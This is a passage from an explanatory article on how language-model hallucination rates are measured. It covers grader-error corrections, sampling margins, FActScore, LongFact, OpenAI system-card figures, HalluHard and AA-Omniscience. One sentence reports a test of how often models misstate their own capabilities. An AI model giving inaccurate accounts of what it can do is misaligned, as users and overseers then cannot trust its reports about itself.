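The company later switched to Gemini 3 Flash and then, on 6 August 2026, to GPT-5.6 Luna. Artificial Analysis (2026) says it chose the newest grader because it agreed strongly with human judgment, and attributes a slight rise in scores to more robust grading. The old graders may have been marking some correct answers wrong, which was the more common error in most of the studies above.

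Most models gained less than a point on the company's Intelligence Index, and the largest gain was 2.7 points. These figures do not show how much AA-Omniscience scores changed, because the company also replaced the graders of two other tests and updated a third test in the same release. If the earlier switch to Gemini 3 Flash happened between November 2025 and March 2026, it may also help explain why several models gained two or three points of accuracy on AA-Omniscience in those months.

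The available evidence suggests that graders favour models from their own developer only slightly, if at all. As a grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people about as well on its own answers as on GPT-4o's. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, GPT-5.6 Sol overstated its own score by 2.0 points and those of three competitors by 0.9 to 1.5 points.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Testers who know how often a grader makes each kind of mistake can correct the error rate. Let f be the share of good answers that the grader wrongly fails and g the share of bad answers that it wrongly passes. The observed error rate then has two parts, the bad answers that the grader catches and the good answers that it fails:

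observed = true × (1 − g) + (1 − true) × f

Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed − f) / (1 − f − g)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models and states it in terms of accuracy. If a benchmark allows abstentions, the correction applies to the error rate over attempted answers.

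Suppose that f is 3 per cent and g is zero. An observed error rate of 50 per cent then means a true rate of about 48 per cent, and an observed rate of 5 per cent means a true rate of about 2 per cent. The grader barely affects the weak model's result but more than doubles the strong model's apparent error rate, because the strong model gives more correct answers for the grader to mark wrong and makes few real errors.

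Faulty reference answers have the same effect, so f should include them. If a faulty question always causes a true answer to be marked wrong, OpenAI's estimate puts f at about 3 per cent before counting grader errors. In OpenAI's check, the grader failed 15 of roughly 960 right answers, which adds 1.6 percentage points. With a combined f of 4.6 per cent, an observed error rate of 5 per cent would mean a true rate below half a per cent.

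In *Beyond Case Law*, the grader failed 15 per cent of the good answers and passed 3 per cent of the bad ones. Its observed error rate of 37.9 per cent corrects to 28 per cent, which is what people found. (The match is exact because f and g come from the same answers.)

Correcting for grader mistakes can also raise a model's error rate. A grader that fails a share f of good answers and passes a share g of bad ones understates the true error rate whenever that rate is above f / (f + g). For example, a grader that fails 2 per cent of good answers and passes 6 per cent of bad ones understates any true error rate above 25 per cent.

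*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that reusing one pair of values for every model can distort a comparison. Suppose two models are each wrong 5 per cent of the time, but the grader marks as wrong 1 per cent of one model's good answers and 4 per cent of the other's, perhaps because the second writes longer responses. The observed error rates are 6.0 and 8.8 per cent. Correcting both with an f of 3 per cent gives 3.0 and 6.0 per cent, so the correction slightly widens the false difference between the models.

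### Sampling error

Even with a perfect grader, a model's result depends on which questions the test happens to include. For an error rate p measured on n questions, the usual 95 per cent margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Observed error rate | Margin with 1,000 questions | Margin with 4,326 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±1.4 points | ±0.6 points |
| 20% | ±2.5 points | ±1.2 points |
| 50% | ±3.1 points | ±1.5 points |

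By this formula, Google's revision doubled the margin of error. The real loss of precision is smaller, because the formula applies to independent questions, and the original's 119 questions about Colombian towns are not independent of each other. Adding questions also wouldn't reduce errors from the grader or from faulty reference answers.

When a model often abstains, its error rate over attempted answers has a wider margin of error because it is based on fewer questions. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted only 339 of the 1,000 revised questions and got 63 per cent of those wrong, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

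If two models' results are independent, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is about 1.4 times as wide as for one model's score. On the revised test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 4.4 points higher than GPT-5's, which is almost exactly that margin. o3 was 0.7 points more accurate than GPT-5, which could easily be chance. Since all the models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question would usually give a narrower margin, but this requires the individual grades, not just the totals.

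Correcting for the grader adds uncertainty, because testers have to estimate f and g from a limited number of answers that people have checked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues include this uncertainty in their margin of error. Suppose a model has an observed error rate of 5 per cent on 1,000 questions. The testers estimated f at 3 per cent by checking 200 good answers, and they found no bad answers that the grader had passed. The corrected rate is 2.1 per cent, with a margin of about 2.8 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 5 per cent. Checking 2,000 good answers instead would reduce the margin to about 1.6 points. For a model with so few errors, checking more good answers would improve the estimate more than adding questions to the test.

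## GPT-5 and the counting of false claims in long answers

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that at most 1 per cent of the claims in long answers by GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were false when the models could browse the web. A month later, Kalai and colleagues reported that GPT-5-mini had answered 26 per cent of SimpleQA questions wrongly. These figures can both be true because they measure different things. OpenAI reported a claim-level error rate, which is the share of checkable claims that are false, and the model largely chose which claims to make. The SimpleQA figure is a share of questions, each of which asked for one hard fact that somebody else had chosen.

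OpenAI took the questions for its long-form tests from two public benchmarks, FActScore and LongFact. FActScore consists of requests for biographies, and LongFact has one set of questions about concepts and another about objects, such as people and places. OpenAI tested five models both with and without browsing. It tested two others, GPT-4o and the version of GPT-5 that answers without reasoning, only without browsing. The table gives the percentage of claims that were false.

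| Model | Concepts, browsing | Concepts, no browsing | Objects, browsing | Objects, no browsing | FActScore, browsing | FActScore, no browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 7.8 |
| o3 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 7.9 | 5.7 | 24.2 |
| o4-mini | 3.1 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 37.7 |
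| GPT-5, no reasoning | – | 0.8 | – | 1.3 | – | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.9 | – | 1.1 | – | 5.6 |

The test measures how well a model finds and reports facts when it can browse, and how well it recalls them when it can't. The results can differ widely: o4-mini's hallucination rate on FActScore was 5 per cent with browsing and 38 per cent without.

SimpleQA is closed-book, so GPT-5-mini's 26 per cent should be compared with its rates without browsing. Those are still only 0.9 to 3.7 per cent, so web access explains little of the gap. Most of it comes from differences in the tests' questions and in what is counted.

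### How a long answer becomes a percentage

Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie was an inspiring scientist. She was born in Warsaw in 1867, moved to Berlin in 1891 and won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry."

A grading program first splits this into seven separate claims: that Curie was a scientist, that she was inspiring, that she was born in Warsaw, that she was born in 1867, that she moved to Berlin in 1891, and that she won each of the two prizes. The program then drops "inspiring", because nobody can check it. It looks up the other six and finds that Curie moved to Paris, not Berlin. One false claim out of six gives a claim-level error rate of 17 per cent.

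The rate depends on how finely the program splits the text. If it treats Curie's place and year of birth as one claim and her two prizes as another, only four claims remain, and the same mistake gives a rate of 25 per cent.

The rate also depends on which statements the program drops. *VERISCORE* (2024) keeps only verifiable claims about events and states, such as that Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993. A program that also kept vague or subjective statements would divide by a larger number of claims, and its rate would rise or fall depending on how it graded them.

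### FActScore and Wikipedia

Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced the biography test in *FActScore* (2023). They asked three systems, all long superseded, for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT split each answer into claims, and human annotators corrected the split. Other annotators then marked each claim as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the question. This cost about $4 per biography.

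The FActScore is the average share of an answer's claims that Wikipedia supports. The first three rows below are from the paper and are in per cent, except for the number of claims. The last two are calculated from its figures.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity AI (with search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | 99.5 | 85.8 | 90.7 |
| Claims per answer | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
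| 100 minus FActScore | 57.5 | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Unsupported share of relevant claims | 51 | 35 | 15 |

Subtracting the FActScore from 100 overstates the hallucination rate because the result includes irrelevant claims. Perplexity AI often copied search results that had little to do with the question, and excluding those claims lowers its rate from 28.5 to 15 per cent.

An unsupported claim isn't always false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity AI's unsupported claims. Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. Another 7, such as an actress's role in a well-known film, were missing from the relevant pages but probably would have appeared there if true. Of the other 10, 5 were subjective, 3 were the annotators' own mistakes, 1 was irrelevant and 1 came from an inconsistency in Wikipedia.

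To check the human marking, the researchers had two people mark the same tenth of the data. They agreed on 96 per cent of the claims from InstructGPT, 90 per cent from ChatGPT and 88 per cent from Perplexity AI.

Min and colleagues also built automatic versions of the test, and their abstract gives an error rate of less than 2 per cent. This rate is the gap between the automatic and human scores for a whole system, so errors on individual claims can cancel out. It also depends on choosing the best method for each system. The method that came within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and ChatGPT was 9.9 points off for Perplexity AI. Another came within 0.1 points for Perplexity AI but was 14 and 17 points off for the other two. Someone testing a new model wouldn't know which method to trust, and the researchers recommend running two and comparing them.

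An error of 2 percentage points hardly matters for a system with a score of 42 per cent, but it is larger than the rate of false claims that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 with browsing. If a grader wrongly rejects 1 in 200 true claims, a model with a measured rate of 1 per cent has a true rate of about 0.5 per cent.

OpenAI's FActScore figures are not on the same scale as the 2023 ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) explains that the company used the benchmark's questions but checked the answers with its own grader, a language model that can browse the web. A true claim that Wikipedia doesn't mention would count against a model in the original test but not necessarily in OpenAI's. The document also gives results from a slightly different run without tools, in which GPT-5's rate on the FActScore questions was 2.8 per cent instead of 3.7, so differences of a percentage point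 between models may mean little.

### Omission instead of abstention

On SimpleQA, a model that doesn't know someone's date of birth can guess or abstain. In a biography, it can also leave the date out. The omission adds nothing to the number of false claims or the total number of claims, and the grading doesn't show that the model faced a choice.

GPT-5-mini's two results can both be right if most claims in its long answers are easier than SimpleQA's questions. It was wrong on 54 per cent of the SimpleQA questions it attempted. Suppose its long answers contain 100 claims in total, with 98 that are easy and true and 2 that are as hard as SimpleQA's questions. About one of those two will be false, so about 1 per cent of all its claims will be false.

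The rate of false claims rises when a question requires specific details about an obscure subject. ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80 per cent for the best-known people to 16 per cent for the least known. Accuracy also fell towards the end of each biography. Min and colleagues suggest that this is partly because common facts, such as nationality, tend to come first, and partly because early errors lead to later ones. Citations also require specific details, and Human Progress quotes a report in *Nature* that GPT-5 got 39 per cent of citations wrong without internet access.

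A short, vague answer can therefore score very well. "Marie Curie was a scientist who was born in Europe and won a major prize" would get a perfect FActScore because it contains no errors. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores missing information and doesn't penalise a model for declining to answer. They recommend reporting the share of requests answered and the average number of claims per answer alongside the score.

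In tests of older open models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B both had FActScores of around 40 per cent, but Alpaca made 17 claims per biography and Vicuna made 46. A Vicuna biography therefore contained about 18 supported claims and 27 unsupported ones, compared with 7 and 10 for Alpaca.

A length penalty discourages very short answers. For example, an evaluator can multiply the FActScore of an answer with n claims by e^(1 − 10/n) whenever n is less than 10. An answer with five claims, all of them supported, then scores 37 per cent instead of 100. An answer with ten or more claims loses nothing, however vague they are. Such a penalty would have barely changed Min and colleagues' results, because even the model with the shortest answers averaged more than 16 claims per answer.

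OpenAI's long-form rates measure only the share of claims that are false. OpenAI states on its developer page that GPT-5 makes "~80% fewer factual errors than o3", but it bases this on rates, which were 81 to 88 per cent lower depending on the test. If GPT-5 made twice as many claims as o3, an 81 per cent lower rate would mean about 62 per cent fewer errors.

Omission may also help explain an odd result in the first table. Without browsing, GPT-4o had a much lower rate than o3 on all three tests (0.9 against 5.9 per cent on LongFact-Concepts, for example), yet it had made more errors than o3 on SimpleQA. If o3 included more doubtful details than GPT-4o in long answers, its rate would rise even if it knew more. The rates alone cannot confirm this, because they don't show how many claims each model made or how specific the claims were.

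### LongFact and F1 at K

LongFact, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, uses a checker called SAFE that searches Google for evidence about each claim. *FactAlign* (2024) used the LongFact-Objects questions, which cover 38 topics, and, like SAFE, asked the model for as many details and examples as possible. A model is less likely to give a short, vague answer to this request than to one that only asks for a biography.

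To save money, *FactAlign* searched Wikipedia instead of Google. Its counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims. These correlations measure agreement between two programs, not with people, and the agreement is weaker for unsupported claims, which a hallucination rate depends on.

SAFE's score, F1 at K, includes a measure of how much an answer covers. Let T be the number of checkable claims in an answer and S the number that the evidence supports. The evaluator chooses K, a target for the number of supported claims.

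precision = S / T

recall at K = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The last line is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, as in SimpleQA's F-score. Suppose one answer has 20 claims, all supported, and another has 100 claims, 90 of them supported. With K = 100, the short answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 20 / 100, or 0.2, so its score is 2 × 1 × 0.2 / 1.2, or 33 per cent. The long answer has a precision and a recall of 0.9, so it scores 90 per cent. The table compares these scores with those for K = 20.

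| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20 | 100 |
| Supported claims | 20 | 90 |
| Claim-level error rate | 0% | 10% |
| F1 at K = 20 | 100% | 95% |
| F1 at K = 100 | 33% | 90% |

The short answer scores higher only if K is below about 22. Choosing K therefore means judging how much detail readers want, much as choosing the penalty L means judging how much harm a wrong answer does.

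Evaluators choose K in different ways. *FactAlign* used 100. *VERISCORE* used the median number of claims in the tested models' answers, calculated separately for each subject area. Using the median makes a model's score depend partly on which other models are tested, because adding several models that write long answers can raise K and lower the other models' scores.

F1 at K also shares the F-score's main flaw. As long as an answer has no more than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to

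F1 at K = 2S / (T + K)

This score has the same form as SimpleQA's F-score, so adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being true is more than half the current score. At K = 100, the short answer above would gain from any extra claim with more than a 17 per cent chance of being true. Once the answer has K supported claims, another claim helps only if it is more likely to be true than the average claim in the answer. A high K therefore rewards models for padding answers with guesses, while a low K lets them stop early.

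*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that researchers use a number such as K because nobody can list every fact that an open-ended answer should contain. But ten trivial facts count as much toward K as ten essential ones. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead extracts reference facts from documents retrieved for each question, then measures how many of those facts the answer covers. This can detect a biography that leaves out what its subject is famous for, though the result depends on which documents the search finds.

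### False claims and answers that contain one

A reader who wants an answer with no errors at all needs the response-level error rate, the share of answers with at least one false claim. If each claim has the same chance e of being false, and the errors are independent, an answer with n claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − e)^n

| Claims in the answer | Claim-level rate of 1% | Claim-level rate of 5% |
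|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

If each answer makes 50 claims, and each claim independently has a 1 per cent chance of being false, about 39 per cent of answers will contain at least one false claim. A developer could truthfully advertise either 1 per cent or 39 per cent as the model's error rate.

Real errors are not independent, since one wrong assumption can produce several false claims. If 100 answers contain 50 claims each, and 50 of the 5,000 claims are false, the claim-level rate is 1 per cent. The response-level rate, which is the share of answers with at least one error, is 50 per cent if every false claim is in a different answer, but only 1 per cent if they are all in the same one. The claim-level rate therefore doesn't determine the response-level rate, even when the length of the answers is known.

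### GPT-5 on ordinary ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI also tested GPT-5 with web search switched on, using prompts that represent real ChatGPT use. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here* reproduces the response-level hallucination rates from the launch. GPT-5 with reasoning had a rate of 4.8 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for o3. GPT-5 without reasoning had a rate of 11.6 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent for GPT-4o.

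The newsletter describes these as reductions of 65 and 26 per cent, but they work out at 78 and 44 per cent, close to the figures of about 80 and 45 per cent in OpenAI's launch post. The newsletter had paired the response-level rates with the reductions in the share of claims that were false, which were 65 and 26 per cent.

The response-level rate fell by more than the claim-level rate, which is the opposite of what the formula above predicts for answers of equal length. This may be because the two rates count different errors. In its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI describes the claim-level rate as the share of claims with any factual error and the response-level rate as the share of responses with a major factual error. If the August figures followed the same rule, GPT-5 may have reduced major errors by more than minor ones. Another possible reason is that GPT-5 made fewer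 claims per answer.

These ordinary conversations reflect everyday use better than LongFact or SimpleQA, because nobody selected them for being hard or for asking about facts. But outsiders cannot rerun them, since they come from OpenAI's users.

Weights & Biases also reports rates from the launch for health questions from a benchmark called HealthBench. GPT-5's rate was 1.6 per cent with reasoning and 3.6 per cent without, compared with 12.9 per cent for o3 and 15.8 per cent for GPT-4o. On these questions o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o, unlike on the long-form tests without browsing.

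### What OpenAI has measured since

A reader who wanted to follow GPT-5's figures into 2026 would find that the test kept changing.

| System card | Questions | What OpenAI counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | LongFact and FActScore; ordinary ChatGPT conversations | False claims; responses with an error |
| GPT-5 addendum, October 2025 | SimpleQA | Right and wrong answers |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Ordinary ChatGPT conversations | False claims; responses with a major error |
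| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Conversations that users had flagged for errors | False claims; responses with an error |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Fact-heavy, user-flagged and high-stakes prompts | False claims; responses with an error |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Conversations that users had flagged for errors | Responses with an error; repeats of the flagged error |

The August and December 2025 cards come closest to forming a series. Aigazine gives these figures from the GPT-5.2 card, in per cent:

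| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Responses with a major error | 7.3 | 8.8 | 5.8 |

The response-level rates exclude minor errors but are still six to seven times the claim-level rates. This is because most responses contain many claims, as OpenAI notes in its announcement of GPT-5.2.

GPT-5's response-level rate was 4.8 per cent in August and 7.3 per cent in December, although both tests used prompts from ordinary conversations and a model with the same name. OpenAI may have changed the model, the sample of conversations, the reasoning effort or the grader. GPT-5.2's rate in the December test was 5.8 per cent, which was better than GPT-5's rate in the same test but would look worse beside GPT-5's August rate.

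The size of the improvement also depends on which predecessor is used for comparison. The announcement compares GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1 and reports 30 per cent fewer responses with errors. GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5 by both measures, and the December figures show a fall of only about 21 per cent from GPT-5. The system card describes GPT-5.2 as on a par with its predecessors or slightly better.

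The 2026 cards use harder prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" on conversations that users had flagged, but that its responses contained an error only 3 per cent less often. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response than GPT-5.4. (The 23 per cent probably means that false claims were 23 per cent less common. Read literally, it would require that GPT-5.4 got no more than 81 per cent of its claims right.)

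Suppose that 10 per cent of GPT-5.4's claims are false and that it makes 10 claims per response. If errors are independent, 65 per cent of its responses contain at least one false claim. If GPT-5.5's claim-level rate is 23 per cent lower, at 7.7 per cent, but it makes about 12.5 claims per response, the share of its responses containing a false claim is only 3 per cent lower. A quarter more claims would therefore cancel nearly all of the improvement for a reader who wants an answer without errors. A reader who wants as many true facts as possible would still prefer GPT-5.5.

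OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) adds prompts about medicine, law and finance, and warns that none of its rates reflect how often the model makes errors in ordinary use. Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, reports that the model made 52.5 per cent fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on these high-stakes prompts, and 37.3 per cent fewer on user-flagged conversations. The headline uses the larger figure. Both figures count individual claims, so the share of responses with an error could have fallen by a different amount.

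User-flagged conversations also favour new models, because they are selected for mistakes made by earlier OpenAI models. A new model that makes as many mistakes overall, but on different questions, will do better on them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors on such conversations than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to repeat the flagged error. This selection effect is especially likely to influence the second result if some of the flagged answers came from Sol or a closely related model. OpenAI cautions that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use.

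The best-known figure for Astra comes from a different test. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2 per cent and Sol 12.2 per cent. The benchmark appears in a table of alignment results, and the page separately describes a test in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities. The benchmark scores also differ by a factor of about three, so the benchmark probably measures false claims about what the model can do, such as which tools it has. The Next Web (2026) reported simply that Astra's "hallucination rate" had fallen from 12.2 to 4.2 per cent. That is about four times GPT-5's 1 per cent on LongFact a year earlier, but the two tests probably count different kinds of error as hallucinations.

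Anthropic's 2026 figures don't continue the series either. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an error rate of 12.1 per cent on a multilingual test of factual knowledge. The model said it was unsure on another 55.2 per cent of the questions, so about 27 per cent of the answers it did give were wrong. The card also includes a test of whether models reject false premises, but Anthropic had made that test harder, so the results can't be compared with those in the company's earlier cards.

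## HalluHard and rankings that reverse between tests

OpenAI found that about 1 per cent of the claims in GPT-5's answers to LongFact questions were false, even without browsing. On HalluHard, a newer test that also checks claims in long answers, the same model has a hallucination rate of 65 per cent. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) say in *HalluHard* that they built the test because older ones had become too easy. With web search, GPT-5 gets 95.1 per cent of SimpleQA right, close to the maximum if about 3 per cent of the questions are faulty.

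HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, published research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. In one legal question, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse. The model must decide whether a witness may testify that, the night before the alleged assault, he said he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The research questions come from papers published up to 2023, half of them with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000.

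After the model answers, a second language model generates a natural follow-up question from the conversation so far. It does this twice, so each conversation contains three answers. All models get the same opening questions, but the follow-ups differ because they depend on each model's earlier answers.

The model must cite a source for its factual claims, except in coding. A grading program extracts the claims, searches the web and reads the sources in full where it can, including PDFs. It checks whether each source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, even though its questions had to have answers that don't change.

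A claim fails the check if its source only partly supports it or if its citation has a wrong detail. The grader rejected one reference because the model gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645. The rate measures how often a citation fails to back up a claim, so a true claim can count as a hallucination.

### What HalluHard divides by

For law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate is the number of failed claims divided by the number of "extracted and verifiable claims". To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the 250 opening questions in each field and sampled up to five claims from each answer, or at most 1,500 per field.

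Coding answers seldom cite sources, so the coding rate is the share of answers with at least one invented package, installation command or function. The published average gives the four fields equal weight and therefore combines three rates measured per claim with one measured per answer.

Abstentions hardly affect the result. The instructions for extracting legal claims exclude hedges and expressions of uncertainty, and the grader must not count any that get through as hallucinations. If a model makes four claims and two fail, its rate is 50 per cent whether it also declined to discuss one other point or ten. The nearest equivalent in a short-answer test is the error rate over attempted answers. The rate also excludes claims without a citation.

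Fan and colleagues argue that sampling a fixed number of claims keeps models comparable when their answers differ in length. Sampling does stop long answers from dominating the total but, like OpenAI's long-form rates, it gives no credit for detail.

### Results with and without web search

The table shows some of the results, in per cent. "Thinking" means that the model reasoned before answering.

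| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 46.9 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 41.2 | 64.8 |
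| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0 | 88.6 | 89.0 | 48.3 | 69.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.1 | 92.9 | 95.7 | 62.5 | 79.5 |

Without web search, GPT-5.2 Thinking has a lower hallucination rate than Claude Opus 4.5 in law, research and medicine, and a higher rate in coding. Turning on search reverses the order in all four fields, although the gap in law is then small.

Fan and colleagues noticed that Claude cited more encyclopedias when it could search and that GPT more often cited research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model that cites an encyclopedia page it has read will pass more often than one that cites a paper it has only seen described, even if the paper is a better source.

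The newest models in the paper are from December 2025. Online posts from mid-2026 reported hallucination rates without web search of 46.8 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking, 50.9 for Claude Sonnet 5, 59.7 for Claude Fable 5 and 74.8 for GLM-5.2, an open model. These figures are second-hand and less certain than the paper's, but if they are right, Fable 5 did no better than Opus 4.5.

Small differences between models may not mean much. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 28.8 per cent at low reasoning effort, 33.5 at medium and 25.7 at high, an odd pattern if effort caused the differences. Each figure is based on nearly 1,500 claims from only 100 conversations, and claims in the same conversation often share a source.

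The grader makes mistakes too. Two graduate students checked more than 120 research claims by hand. The grader agreed with them 97.0 per cent of the time on whether the reference was right and 87.9 per cent of the time on whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other 92.5 per cent of the time on the second question. Fan and colleagues describe cases where the grader was too strict or too lenient, but they don't count them, so readers can't correct the hallucination rates for its errors.

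### The same models on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience ranks several of these models very differently. Its published rate divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct. The table's last column instead divides them by attempted answers, leaving out partly correct ones.

| Model, per cent | HalluHard | AA-Omniscience, as published | AA-Omniscience, over attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
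| Gemini 3 Pro | 62 | 88 | 43 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 65 | 81 | 56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 91 | 44 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80 | 26 | 58 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 has by far the lowest published hallucination rate of the four models on AA-Omniscience and by far the highest on HalluHard. Most of this disagreement disappears when the rates are calculated over attempted answers only. Gemini 3 Pro then ranks first on both tests, and Haiku ranks last on both, or about level with GPT-5 if partly correct answers count as attempts.

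The rank correlation between two tests is 1 if they rank models in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. For these four models, the correlation between HalluHard and AA-Omniscience is −0.4 with the published rates and 0.8 with the rates over attempted answers. Four models are far too few to estimate how well the tests agree in general. The settings also don't match exactly, since GPT-5 ran at medium reasoning effort on HalluHard and high effort on AA-Omniscience.

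The ranking of GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 also reverses between tests. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 28.1 per cent for GLM-5.2. For Fable 5, a figure of 48 per cent circulated online, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gave 55 per cent at launch, also in June, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 63.6 per cent by September. GLM-5.2 has the lower rate on all of these figures, but the posts about HalluHard put its rate 15 points above Fable 5's.

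| AA-Omniscience, per cent | GLM-5.2 (June) | Fable 5 (June) | Fable 5 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25 | 61 | 65 |
| Error rate over non-correct responses | 28 | 55 | 64 |
| Error rate over all questions | 21 | 21 | 22 |
| Error rate over attempted answers | 45 | 26 | 25 |

(Fable 5's accuracy in June is worked out from its hallucination rate and its net score of 40.)

The two models answered about the same share of all questions wrongly. But GLM-5.2 attempted fewer than half of the questions and got 45 per cent of those wrong, while Fable 5 got about a quarter of its attempts wrong. Fable 5 is therefore ahead on AA-Omniscience too when only attempted questions are counted.

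Fable 5's hallucination rate rose by nearly 9 points over the summer, although its share of wrong answers hardly changed. The rate rose because the model's accuracy went up, which left fewer non-correct responses to divide the wrong answers by. Artificial Analysis switched to a new grader in August, which may explain the change.

The name "Fable 5" also covers more than one model. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 at maximum effort, with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as a fallback for requests that Fable's safeguards blocked. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Opus answered about 8 per cent of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. A HalluHard run with a different fallback would have tested a somewhat different system.

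### Which explanations the evidence can separate

The denominator explains much of the reversal, since changing it on one test brings the two rankings much closer together. It doesn't explain all of it, because Haiku and GPT-5 have nearly the same rate over attempted answers on AA-Omniscience but are 15 points apart on HalluHard.

Differences in subject matter are an unlikely cause. AA-Omniscience also covers law, health, science and software, and Haiku did worse than GPT-5 Thinking and both Gemini models in all four of HalluHard's fields, so no reweighting of those fields would change its place. More generally, HalluHard's fields rank models in much the same order. For the 15 model configurations that Fan and colleagues tested without web search, the rank correlations, calculated from their results table, are:

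| | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Research | – | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Medicine | – | – | 0.72 |

Model rankings are most similar across the three fields that use citations. The coding ranking differs more. DeepSeek Reasoner, for example, is in the middle of the list for medicine and last for coding. The difference may be due to the subject, but the coding rate also counts whole answers instead of claims.

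Two tests on the same subject could still rank models differently if they contain different shares of obscure facts. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions, some about obscure but real works and others about invented subjects, such as the elevation of the fictitious Mount Everbriar. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and guess on the obscure ones, perhaps because a little-known painting is just familiar enough to prompt an answer.

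Citations give models an extra way to fail. Fan and colleagues report how often two models gave a wrong reference on the research questions. Since a wrong reference always counts as a hallucination, readers can work out how often the remaining claims failed.

| Research questions, per cent | Hallucination rate | Wrong reference | Unsupported, among claims with a correct reference |
|---|---|---|---|
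| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 75.3 | 28.1 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, web search | 52.6 | 6.4 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0 | 38.6 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 29.6 | 7.0 | 24 |

Wrong references account for less than half of each rate. Most of the failures are claims that cite a real source which doesn't fully support them. Some of these claims are false, and others are true but come from somewhere else or go slightly beyond the source. The grader failed one answer about Carol Dweck's book on learning because its sample questions for a physics class weren't in the book. Unless someone checks the unsupported claims against other sources, nobody can say how many are false, or how much of the gap between LongFact's 1 per cent and HalluHard's 65 per cent is due to the citation rule.

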